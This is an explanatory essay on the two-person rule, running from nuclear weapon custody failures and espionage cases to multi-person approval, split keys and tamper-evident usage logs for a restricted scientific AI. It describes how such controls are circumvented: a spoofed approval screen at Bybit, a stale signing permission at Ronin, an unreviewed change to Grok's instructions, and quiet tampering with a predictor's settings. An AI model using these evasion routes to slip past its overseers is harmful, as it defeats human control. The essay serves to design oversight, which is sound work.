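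The aircraft sat on the tarmac at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload it, followed the procedure and found the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have jettisoned them without knowing what they were dropping. The Air Force's civilian secretary and chief of staff both resigned in June 2008 after this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*.

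If each of the four groups independently missed one error in ten, all four would miss the same error about once in 10,000 cases. Their errors were not independent, because everyone believed that the load was inert and that somebody else had checked it. Raaberg summarised the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification". The Defense Science Board found that the habits behind the failure had built up over years. To save time, crews hitched up the trailer while the first check was still going on. Bomber units had stopped using the signed form that recorded each handover of a weapon, although the missile force kept it for its own warheads. Some crew members did not think that the instruction to "verify" a payload meant looking at it.

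Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996, with one unsatisfactory grade in 2003. In June 2007 a two-person handling crew failed a surprise evaluation of the procedures for entering storage and checking missiles, and the sergeant on that crew was doing the same job on 29 August. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's review, told senators the inspections had become too narrow.

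The people at Minot were careless rather than malicious, so the case doesn't show how well the rule works against a deliberate thief. But a thief would have faced the same checks, and would have needed only to act as if the load were routine to get past them.

### Missile crews

The failures among the missile crews were more deliberate. A crew of two works a 24-hour shift and one may sleep, but safety rules require both to be awake when the blast door to their control centre is open. Otherwise an intruder would face only one alert officer, and the sleeping officer could not see what his partner was doing.

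In April 2013, at Minot, one officer opened the door to take a food delivery from the base's chef while the other slept on an authorised break, according to Fox 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013). In May, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a maintenance worker entered a centre through the open door, found the crew's deputy commander asleep and reported it. The deputy first denied it, then confessed and said that her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. According to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, an Associated Press story, the Malmstrom crew commander forfeited $3,045 in pay for each of two months and faced a discharge board. One of the Minot officers lost $2,246 a month for two months, and the other, who admitted having done it a few times before, received a letter of admonishment. Officials told the Associated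 Press that such violations had happened more often without detection.

In both cases the two officers went along with each other. At Malmstrom the crew commander outranked the deputy who was supposed to check him, and a worker outside the crew made the report. A deputy who depends on the commander's good opinion is a weaker check than an independent second person would be.

Other protections could still work when a crew failed. In July 2008 a Minot crew fell asleep in a rest area while responsible for a container of launch codes. The Air Force concluded that the codes had stayed locked up and nothing had been compromised, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Procedural Violation*.

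A larger scandal came to light in January 2014, when the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. That March, officials said in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that 100 officers had come under investigation and that the allegations against nine had proved unfounded. Four officers at the centre had sent out answers by text message and photograph, including a photograph of a classified answer. The cheating went back as far as November 2011. The wing had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so the remaining 91 were almost half. If the wing had paired its officers at random, both members would have been implicated in nearly a quarter of crews.

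The two-person rule did not govern these tests, and cheating on one is far less serious than misusing a missile. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said at the briefing that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. But all of them had been through the reliability screening, and they worked in pairs in a system that relies on people reporting each other. Five officers knew of the cheating and said nothing, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. The Air Force discovered it only because investigators looking into drug use searched some officers' phones. It conceded in its report that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

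The investigators put much of the blame on pressure from leaders. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes the finding that leaders had been "tacitly" condoning rule-bending while demanding high scores. The Air Force removed nine of the wing's officers from leadership posts and accepted the wing commander's resignation.

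### The order that needs no second person

All these rules bind only the people below the president. He can order the use of nuclear weapons on his own, and no law requires the defence secretary, the generals or Congress to agree. He may consult advisers if there is time. He then proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with a code he carries on a card, and they send out a coded order. Two people check that message at each stage, and the launch crew compares it with codes locked in their safe. These checks establish that the order is genuine, but nobody checks whether the president is sober, sane or acting lawfully. Even an unlawful order would meet the surety rules, because under them an authorised detonation is one that the president has authorised.

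In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training to be a launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, asked how he could be sure that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It held that a launch officer had no need to know, and Hering replied that he did, as a human being. In 1975 a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He lost his career. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote about the case in *Harper's* in 1978 and in *How the End Begins* (2011), reports that Hering went on to drive trucks.

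The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began partly as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, because he didn't want generals to make that decision. The later argument for sole authority is that it allows a fast response. A Russian land-based missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and once officers had confirmed the warning, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire before the attack destroyed American missiles. Requiring a second person's approval could use up those minutes, and an enemy might try to kill whoever had to give it. For similar reasons, presidents have at times delegated some authority to commanders in advance.

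Officers can refuse an unlawful order, and defenders of the system regard that as the remaining check. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, made this point to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017, but when a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he didn't know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out at the same hearing that a president could replace the people who refused. James Schlesinger, defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last days in office, later recalled asking commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, a precaution he improvised with no basis in law.

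The speed argument is weaker when the United States would strike first, because the president would choose the moment. Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that a first-strike order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Some members of Congress have gone further and introduced bills to forbid a first strike unless Congress has declared war, but none has passed. The president appoints both officials, but each would have to put his name to the order. The head of an AI custodian who could demand unmonitored access would be in a similar position to the president's, though usually without a ten-minute deadline as an excuse.

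### Cipher keys and system administrators

Secret agencies have mostly adopted the two-person rule after a betrayal. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer and communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. With the keys and some knowledge of the machines, Soviet intelligence could read the Navy's encrypted messages. After retiring in 1976, he relied on Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still serving, and recruited his own brother and son. A Soviet defector later said the ring had enabled the KGB to read more than a million messages. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after his former wife reported him. The Navy had not discovered the spying itself.

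The men who copied the keys had clearances and legitimate reasons to handle them, and they were often alone when they did. After the arrests the Navy tightened its rule of "two-person integrity", which requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the most sensitive keys. The safe has two combination locks, and no one may know both combinations. The effect of the change is hard to judge because the Navy also moved from printed key lists to electronic distribution, which left fewer keys to photograph. The rule also offers little protection when the two people collude. Walker recruited a friend and members of his family, and the locks would have done little to stop them if two of them had worked the same watch.

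Edward Snowden had a similar kind of access to computer systems. He worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), for a time as a system administrator, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. That June the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators, whose privileges let them move data that ordinary users could not. Separate controls governed analysts' searches of surveillance data.

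Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the privileged-access measures that the agency had adopted to secure its networks. The *New York Times* obtained a redacted copy of his 2016 report in 2017. The agency had brought in two-person controls for its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock the server racks and had no guidance on who managed the keys. It had not required a second proof of identity from all its high-risk users. It also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or finished installing the software meant to monitor them.

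In August 2016, the month of the report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked for the agency. Prosecutors said he had been taking secret material home for about twenty years. Much of the theft happened before the new rules, but he was still working on classified programmes three years after they were announced.

### Whether more guards make a weapon safer

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding more people, a natural response to failures like these, can make nuclear facilities less secure. He gave three reasons. An extra guard may be the insider who helps the thieves, or may fail for the same reason as the others. Guards who know that colleagues are also watching may make less effort, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who believe they are well protected may take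 risks they would otherwise avoid.

The risk of an insider threat grows with the size of the guard force. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of fifty has about a 5 percent chance. If a single insider is enough to defeat the defences, hiring the forty extra guards makes the facility nearly five times as vulnerable from within. They may still be worth hiring if the main danger is an armed attack from outside.

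At Minot, each group relied on the others to have looked, which closely fits the argument about shirking. Malmstrom also supports the view that more supervision can teach people to hide mistakes. Wilson told reporters that commanders had tried to eliminate all human error through constant testing and inspection, and that this had alienated crews and kept them from admitting weaknesses. Kristensen writes in *Defense Science Board* that when the board reviewed the Air Force's nuclear units again, three and a half years after the Minot flight, it recommended fewer inspections.

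Sagan's calculation about insiders doesn't apply directly to the two-person rule, however. An extra guard with his own keys is another person thieves could corrupt, whereas requiring a second person's consent means they must corrupt one more. His points about shared failures and shirking apply to both arrangements, but the danger of adding a traitor applies mainly where one person's access is enough.

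The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping parts can make an organisation more reliable than any one of them, provided they fail independently. Engineers get that independence by using different components, and an organisation would have to get it from people with different training, employers and bosses. The maintenance worker who reported the open door at Malmstrom was outside the crew's chain of command. The crew that found the warheads at Barksdale worked at a different base from the people who had mistaken them for inert missiles. But the bomber's careless aircrew also came from Barksdale, so working at a different base did not guarantee that people would catch the mistake.

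Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers on what they call high-reliability organisations offered another answer. They studied aircraft carriers, where sailors at several posts watch each landing and even a junior one can call a halt without fear of punishment. They argued that redundancy works when people expect errors and get credit for pointing them out. Sagan had already replied to this view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents in the American nuclear force. He found that its officers were often disciplined and well trained but had strong reasons to hide mistakes from their superiors, so the organisation learned less from them than it should have. The two accounts disagree mainly about how often an organisation will let a second person do the job well, and Hering, for example, was dismissed for asking a question in a classroom.

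## Requiring several people to approve use of a scientific AI

A custodian applying the two-person rule to a scientific predictor has to decide which actions are critical. The main candidates are copying the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model), changing its settings or filters, submitting a sensitive question, and releasing an answer.

### One question, four approvals

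Suppose a virus is spreading among cattle, and a ministry of agriculture asks the custodian which mutations would let it escape the existing vaccine. Vaccine makers need the answer to prepare, but someone could also use it to cause a worse outbreak. A virologist on the custodian's staff takes on the question.

The custodian runs its most dangerous questions on a computer with no network connection, so a technician must first copy the AI's weights onto it. Approval matters most for this step, because anyone who leaves with a copy can then use the AI without permission. Two security officers, who don't need to know any virology, confirm that the copy goes only to that machine and that the technician erases it when the work ends.

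The guardrail would probably block the question, so the virologist asks for a higher threshold. One engineer writes the change and another reads its exact text before it takes effect. The change should apply only to this machine and expire at the end of the day, since people tend to forget exemptions once they no longer need them.

Another virologist, preferably from a different team, should approve the question itself, because the approver must be able to judge it. She should approve the exact wording rather than the topic, because "Which mutations would defeat the vaccine?" and "How would someone produce them?" share a topic. She should also approve any follow-up questions.

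All of these people gave their approval before knowing what the predictor would answer, but whoever approves the release has seen the answer and can still prevent harm if it is worse than anyone expected. That works only if the machine shows the answer to the reviewer first, because a virologist who has already seen it can remember it even if the reviewer refuses to release it. The reviewer might send the ministry a list of strains to watch for, give vaccine makers more detail under contract, and withhold the rest.

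A custodian can't require several people to approve every question. If 200 researchers each ask 20 questions a day and an approver spends three minutes on each, the approvals take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full time. If only one question in a hundred counts as sensitive, an approver can spend half an hour on each and three people can do the job. An automatic filter would have to pick out those questions. An insider who could edit the filter could avoid approval altogether, so changes to the filter need approval too.

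### Quorums and split keys

Quorum approval extends the two-person rule to larger groups by allowing an action only when k of n named people agree. A custodian might require three of five directors to approve any copying of the weights. If software counts the approvals, whoever administers it can change the number required. The custodian can prevent this by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among the approvers, so that a copy is useless until enough of them contribute their parts.

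Simply cutting the key in half works badly. Someone who holds ten digits of a 20-digit key has only ten left to guess, and losing either half destroys the key. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a better method in 1979, which relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Say the secret is 7. The custodian picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

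The secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Each of three keyholders receives one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can recover the line. For example, the holders of (1, 10) and (3, 16) calculate the slope as (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, then subtract it from 10 to get the secret, 7. One holder alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

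With ordinary numbers, a share still reveals something about the secret. If the holder of (1, 10) knows that the slope is positive, they know the secret is less than 10. Real systems prevent this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5, and the holder of 10 learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope. Real keys use far larger primes. To require three people instead of two, the custodian adds a squared term, which turns the line into a curve that takes three points to determine.

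When a key is split into shares, whoever created it knows the whole key, and once two people combine their shares, someone could copy it. The usual solution is to create and rebuild the key inside a sealed device that never displays it. The split key still protects the weights only in storage. While the predictor is running, the computer has to work with the decrypted weights, so the approval of individual questions depends on software and the people who maintain it.

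Keyholders must also be able to see what they are approving. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so the signers, including the chief executive, thought they were approving a routine transfer when they were handing over control of the account. The required number of people had signed, and none of them was dishonest. An administrator who controlled the predictor's approval screen could deceive its keyholders in the same way.

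### The arithmetic of collusion

If each staff member has a probability p = 0.01 of being corruptible, independently of the others, the probability that both the requester and the approver are corruptible is p², or one in 10,000, as with the two missile officers.

But two colleagues often have the same boss, the same grievance or the same financial interest in the outcome. Engineers deal with a similar problem when two backup pumps share a power supply, and their usual formula divides failures into those with a private cause and those with a shared one. Let b be the fraction of corruption that has a shared cause, and suppose that such a cause corrupts everybody it touches. The probability of a corrupt pair is then approximately

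(1 − b)²p² + bp

If b is 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, so the total is about 0.0011. A corrupt pair is therefore about eleven times as likely when a tenth of the corruption has a shared cause as when none of it does.

Requiring a third person to agree barely helps, because the first term almost vanishes but the second remains, and the total is still 0.0010. Reducing b to 0.01 with only two people brings the total down to about 0.0002. The custodian gains much more from an approver who answers to somebody else than from a third approver in the same department. Nobody knows p or b for a real institution, but b can be large. At Malmstrom, pressure from the same commanders helped draw almost half of the launch officers into the investigation of shared test answers.

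A requester who can choose his approver is far more likely to get a corruptible one than a requester who can't. If each of 20 eligible approvers independently has a 1 percent chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least one of them is corruptible is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Requiring two approvers from the same list reduces the chance that the requester can find enough corruptible approvers to 1.7 percent. If a single approver is assigned at random and a refusal is final, the chance of getting a corruptible one is 1 percent. If the requester can withdraw refused requests and draw up to ten times, it rises to almost 10 percent.

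He also has to find the corruptible person without approaching an honest one who would report him. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this problem. Participants in groups of six could cheat the experimenter together, but each also had a reason to double-cross his or her partner. Some saw only their current partner's past reports, while others saw everyone's and could tell who had made them. The public information helped people cheat together, and the limited information led to betrayal. Staff who have worked together for years already know a lot about each other's past behavior, and a list of who approved what would tell them more. The custodian's auditors should see that list, but requesters should not.

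Collusion is common in detected frauds. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, of whom 62 percent had colluded with others. The colluders tended to be more senior than lone fraudsters and to have worked longer at the company, which is an argument for rotating approvers. These figures exclude undetected frauds, which may differ.

### Do two people behave better than one?

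The arithmetic assumes that honesty is a fixed trait, but a partner can change how honestly people behave. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of strangers play 20 rounds of a dice game. One player rolled a die in private and reported a number, then the other did the same. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match in about 16.7 percent of rounds. The pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent of rounds, while people who played both parts alone reported them in 55 percent. Half of the second players claimed a match in every round.

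Matches fell sharply, to about 42 percent, when the second player received a flat euro whatever happened. This was still well above the honest rate, so some people lied purely for a stranger's benefit. A further experiment in Britain produced similar results. Approvers should therefore not benefit from saying yes, which rules out people who would be co-authors of the resulting paper or whose budget depends on the project. But the second player was not there to check the first and could not see his roll, so the experiment is weaker evidence about inspectors than about accomplices.

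*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested something closer to a real approval rule. A participant acting as a client could offer a bribe to an official, who could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and pay a small amount to deliver a favour. The favour helped the client but cost the public more than the two of them gained. Either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders stood in for the public. In some sessions two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

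Corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time with one official and 47 percent with two, or 42 percent when the two had to split the bribe. If the officials had decided independently, adding a second could only have reduced corruption. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found more corruption in groups than in individuals, among both those who paid bribes and those who took them.

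Part of Schickora's result probably reflects foresight rather than worse morals. The same people met for ten rounds, so an official who took a bribe without returning the favour could expect smaller bribes later. Pairs of officials were better at seeing this and kept the bargain more often, especially when the bribe was large. An insider who needs only one answer from the predictor would have no such long relationship with the approvers, but one who trades on its answers every month would.

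The most encouraging experimental result comes from *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), which required two people to agree before paying a bribe, rather than before accepting one. This made no difference when they played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. According to *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), those two people could not talk to each other, whereas the participants in the studies by Schickora and by Bühren and colleagues could.

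Horten tested whether talking explains the difference. The evidence is weak because it comes from a student's seminar paper whose participants earned snacks rather than money, but the numbers fit the formula above well. Without a chat window, each official accepted half of the bribes, and both accepted in 25 percent of cases, as expected if they chose independently. With chat, each accepted 52 percent, and both accepted in 41 percent of cases, compared with the 27 percent expected from independent choices. Talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made their decisions match more often.

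A custodian can easily require approvers to record their decisions before they discuss the request, much as the members of the reformed cotton board made their own estimates before comparing them. The drawback is that an approver who can't talk to anyone may misunderstand a technical question. Letting approvers send the requester written questions, which others can read later, seems a reasonable compromise.

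*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in experiments where partners could lie for gain. People lied more when their partners lied, and more as a task went on. They lied less when a third party would suffer, and less in field studies than in laboratories. A custodian may therefore find it harder to recruit approvers to help make a weapon than to help with a profitable trade that seems to have no victim. Most of these experiments involve small sums and strangers who can lie without punishment, so the rates of lying they found shouldn't be applied to a custodian's staff.

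An approver can also fail by choosing not to look. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe leaders' wilful ignorance of their subordinates' dishonesty as a primary case of collaborative corruption, and give the example of Volkswagen's top managers, who deliberately ignored a fraudulent way of making emissions look lower. Honest approvers may stop paying attention because they rely on one another, as Sagan warned of guards. Airports deal with inattention by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray operators' screens and recording who spots them. A custodian could similarly plant improper requests among real ones to measure how often approvers look and give them a reason to read every request.

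### What AI companies require

AI companies have said the most about using multi-person approval to protect model weights. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that employees need temporary approval from multiple people to access storage containing model weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, that it required two people to authorise access to weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are very large files, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft that both approvers allowed.

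These rules serve a narrower purpose than a custodian would need. Anthropic's security standard at that time excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, meaning broadly people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. These are the people a two-person rule most needs to guard against. Neither announcement required a second person to approve a researcher's question. Acharya and Delaney think the industry's security measures are probably insufficient against advanced threats and want companies to learn from nuclear and biological research. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of internal access based on need and perhaps security clearance, which would reduce the number of people who could collude.

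Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for the version of xAI's Grok that replies to users on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the change was unauthorised, broke its policies and had circumvented its process for reviewing such changes, but it did not name the person responsible. Three months earlier, Grok had been instructed to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which an xAI engineer also blamed on an employee acting without approval.

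xAI had a review rule, but its systems accepted a change that nobody had reviewed. To stop people who are willing to break such a rule, the system that loads the AI's instructions has to reject any text that lacks a second person's digital signature, and the person who writes the text must not be able to alter that system. xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the instructions.

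Users noticed the change to Grok within hours because its replies were public and bizarre. A restricted predictor has few users, and if someone tampered with its instructions so that it gave a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the answer would look ordinary. One way to catch such tampering is to ask the system the same test questions every day and compare the answers, which is easy with a predictor that keeps no memory between questions. The tester has to keep the questions secret from whoever controls the settings, who could otherwise leave those answers unchanged while altering others.

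### One to stop, several to start

A quorum makes misuse harder, but it also slows the response when something goes wrong. Custodians can avoid this conflict by requiring several people to approve starting the system and letting any one of them stop it. This is safer because a mistaken start might release something that nobody can take back, while a mistaken stop wastes some hours of work. Similarly, junior sailors on an aircraft carrier may halt a landing but not order one.

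If any one of 20 people can stop the system, conspirators must recruit all 20 or hide from the rest. But this also makes needless stops more likely. If each person has a 1 percent chance of stopping the system needlessly in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 18 percent. The added protection is worth that risk for most research, but not for a predictor that doctors are relying on in an epidemic.

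The custodian has to define "stop" carefully, because switching off the usage log or the guardrail removes a protection and so should need the quorum. Similarly, one person might be allowed to lower the guardrail's threshold, which blocks more answers, while raising it takes several people. When approvers don't answer, the request should fail, as it did when Schickora's officials could not agree. An emergency in which nobody answers is a separate problem.

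An insider could abuse the power to stop the system, for example by halting a rival's project or a question whose answer might embarrass him. Anyone who stops the system should therefore have to give a name and a reason, and a quorum that excludes that person should be able to restart it. But if the executives can assemble that quorum in five minutes from people they appointed, a junior employee's stop will not last long, though it will still leave evidence that someone objected.

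### Keys held by different institutions

Approvers within one institution usually all answer ultimately to the same chief executive, who can reassign those who refuse. This makes b very large for any request he supports. Davidson and colleagues say that an AI company's security should protect against its own senior executives. Dividing the key among institutions is one way to do this, because a chief executive can't dismiss someone who works for a regulator, a university or a foreign government.

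The internet's address system has worked roughly like this since 2010. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the system's master signing key in sealed devices at two American sites. Volunteers from different countries hold the physical keys to boxes containing the cards that activate the devices, and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must take part. ICANN streams each signing ceremony online. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so several mailed their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. ICANN signed nine months of material instead of the usual three to avoid repeating this soon. The arrangement was open and sensible, but it gave one organisation keys that had been spread across several countries.

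Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, required five of its nine keyholders to sign any withdrawal, but one company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was overloaded and got temporary permission to sign for a fifth keyholder, which let it approve withdrawals alone. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 hackers broke into Sky Mavis, gained all five signatures and took around $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer couldn't withdraw money.

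Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring several approvals. Suppose each keyholder is corruptible with probability 0.01 and answers the same day with probability 0.9, all independently.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that enough are corruptible | Chance of a same-day decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73% |
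| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Spare keyholders help a great deal. Requiring approval from three of five keyholders is both safer and faster than requiring it from two of three, at least on these assumptions. In practice, an outside institution will answer more slowly than a colleague, since its representative may need legal advice or permission from superiors. A custodian could require outside approval for copying weights or changing filters, which happen rarely, and let its own staff approve most questions put to the AI.

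Requiring several approvals also makes questions harder to keep secret, because each keyholder has to read a question to judge it. A drug company may not want three other institutions to see its unpublished compound, and a defence ministry may refuse to share its questions at all. Keyholders who see only a summary, such as "vaccine question, ministry of agriculture", can approve quickly but can't tell an innocent question from a harmful one. Anyone who reads a question can also leak it or trade on it, so the trading ban would have to cover keyholders too.

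Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the capabilities themselves with multiple independent stakeholders so that no small group has exclusive access. They also advise governments against putting all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Unlike split keys, which require several institutions to consent before anyone can use the system, sharing lets each institution use it without asking the others. Sharing also weakens the commercial advantage described earlier and allows institutions to test each other's claims about the system.

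But sharing access also raises the chance that someone will misuse the system. If each of five independent custodians has a 1 percent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will is almost 5 percent. Whether sharing is worth this risk depends on which danger is greater. If the harm comes from one group knowing what nobody else knows, as with trading or political advantage, five holders are safer than one. If a single answer could help someone make a weapon, every extra holder adds risk, and the case for split keys is stronger.

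Requiring several people to approve each use can be combined with shared access. The weights stay in one place under a key split among several holders, and several institutions have the right to submit questions under the same approval rules. No partner then needs its own copy, and the custodian loses its monopoly on the answers. The custodian could still delay its partners' questions or tamper with the filters that apply to them, so the partners would also need a say over the settings.

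## Keeping a complete and unaltered record of every use

Keyholders who approve a question need a usage record to tell whether the custodian ran that question and no others. Cryptography can show whether anyone has changed the record's entries, but it can't show that every use produced an entry. This matters because an insider who plans to misuse the system would rather keep the use out of the record than alter an entry afterward.

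### What an entry should contain

Each entry needs the name of a person, even when software sent the question. An AI agent may start other agents, and every request they make should carry the name of the person who started the first one. The entry also needs the exact question, including any standing instructions and background text sent with it, because an administrator could tamper with those. It should include the asker's stated purpose so that a reviewer can compare it with the question. A query about a drug company's trial would look odd if the stated purpose were "cattle vaccine". The entry should also name the approvers and include the text each of them saw, since that text can differ from what they are approving, as it did for the signers at Bybit.

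The model version and filter settings matter because one configuration may refuse a question that another answers in full. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, explains that the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and flagged 62, apart from deliberate tests, but found no evidence of concerning misuse. If a separate system had recorded the filters' status in every entry, millions of entries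 would have shown that they were off.

The last two items are the amount of computing used, which helps an auditor look for missing entries, and who opened the answer, printed it, or passed it to another program. The custodian should record the question before the system runs and the answer afterwards, so that a question without an answer reveals a crash or interference. The record also needs an entry for each change to the settings and each copy made of the weights.

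### Showing that nobody changed an entry

The custodian can protect the log with the same kind of hash function that seals its predictions. In a hash chain, the custodian combines each new entry's hash with the previous value in the chain, so every value depends on all the entries before it. In a simplified version with two-digit numbers, the new value is the remainder when 31x + 17y is divided by 97, where x is the previous value and y is the new entry's hash. Suppose the chain starts from 0 and the first two entries have hashes 14 and 53. The first value is the remainder of 17 × 14 = 238, which is 44, and the second is the remainder of 31 × 44 + 17 × 53 = 2,265, which is 34.

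| Entry | What it records | Entry's hash | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | A virologist asks about the cattle vaccine | 14 | 44 |
| 2, Monday | A reviewer sends the ministry a list of strains | 53 | 34 |
| 3, Tuesday | An engineer raises the guardrail's threshold | 78 | 52 |
| 4, Tuesday | A chemist asks about an enzyme | 26 | 17 |

Suppose the reviewer sent the ministry more than she should have, and an administrator rewrites entry 2 to hide it. If the new text has the hash 60, the chain becomes 44, 56, 55, 13. If he deletes the entry instead, it becomes 44, 71, 24. Anyone who knows that the chain ended in 17 can see that the record has changed. A forger could easily defeat this toy example by trying different wordings until one gave 53 again, but a real hash function has so many possible outputs that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

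The administrator could still recalculate the whole chain and claim that it had always ended in 13, so someone outside his control must already have a record of the original ending, 17. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking documents in this way in 1991, later founded a company that printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week. To falsify an old document, a forger would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

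Checking one entry against a chain means recalculating every later value, which is slow for a log with millions of entries. A Merkle tree is faster because it combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. With the same rule, 14 and 53 give 74, 78 and 26 give 47, and 74 and 47 give the root, 86. The custodian regularly signs a summary containing the number of entries, the time and the root, and sends it to outside witnesses, such as a university or a foreign institute, who never see the questions. In this example, the witnesses receive "two entries, 74" on Monday night and "four entries, 86" on Tuesday.

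To check that entry 3 is in the log, an auditor asks for the entry and two other numbers, 26 and 74. She hashes the entry to get 78, combines 78 with 26 to get 47, and combines 74 with 47 to get 86, which matches the witnesses' figure. For a log of a million entries, she would need only 20 such numbers. To check that nobody has removed or rewritten Monday's entries, she takes the 74 that the witnesses received on Monday, asks for the 47, and confirms that together they give 86. If the administrator had rewritten entry 2, Monday's two entries would give 96 instead of 74, and he could not connect the witnesses' 74 to his new log.

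Witnesses should make this second check before they countersign a new summary. They also have to compare summaries with each other, or the custodian could keep two logs and show a different one to each witness.

### Finding uses that left no entry

Missing entries are hard to reconstruct. In December 2013 the *New York Times* reported that officials thought they might never know everything Edward Snowden had taken, partly because the NSA site in Hawaii where he worked had not installed up-to-date monitoring software.

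Web browsers handle a similar problem well by requiring public logs. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and created hundreds of false ones. DigiNotar's records did not list them all. Google engineers then designed public certificate logs built as Merkle trees, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that come without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is now of little use to a thief. A custodian could copy this by having the machine that runs the predictor withhold each answer until the log returns a signed receipt for the question. An offline machine, like the one for the cattle virus, can't contact the log, so it should keep its own chain, and the two security officers should take the final value out before the technician wipes the machine.

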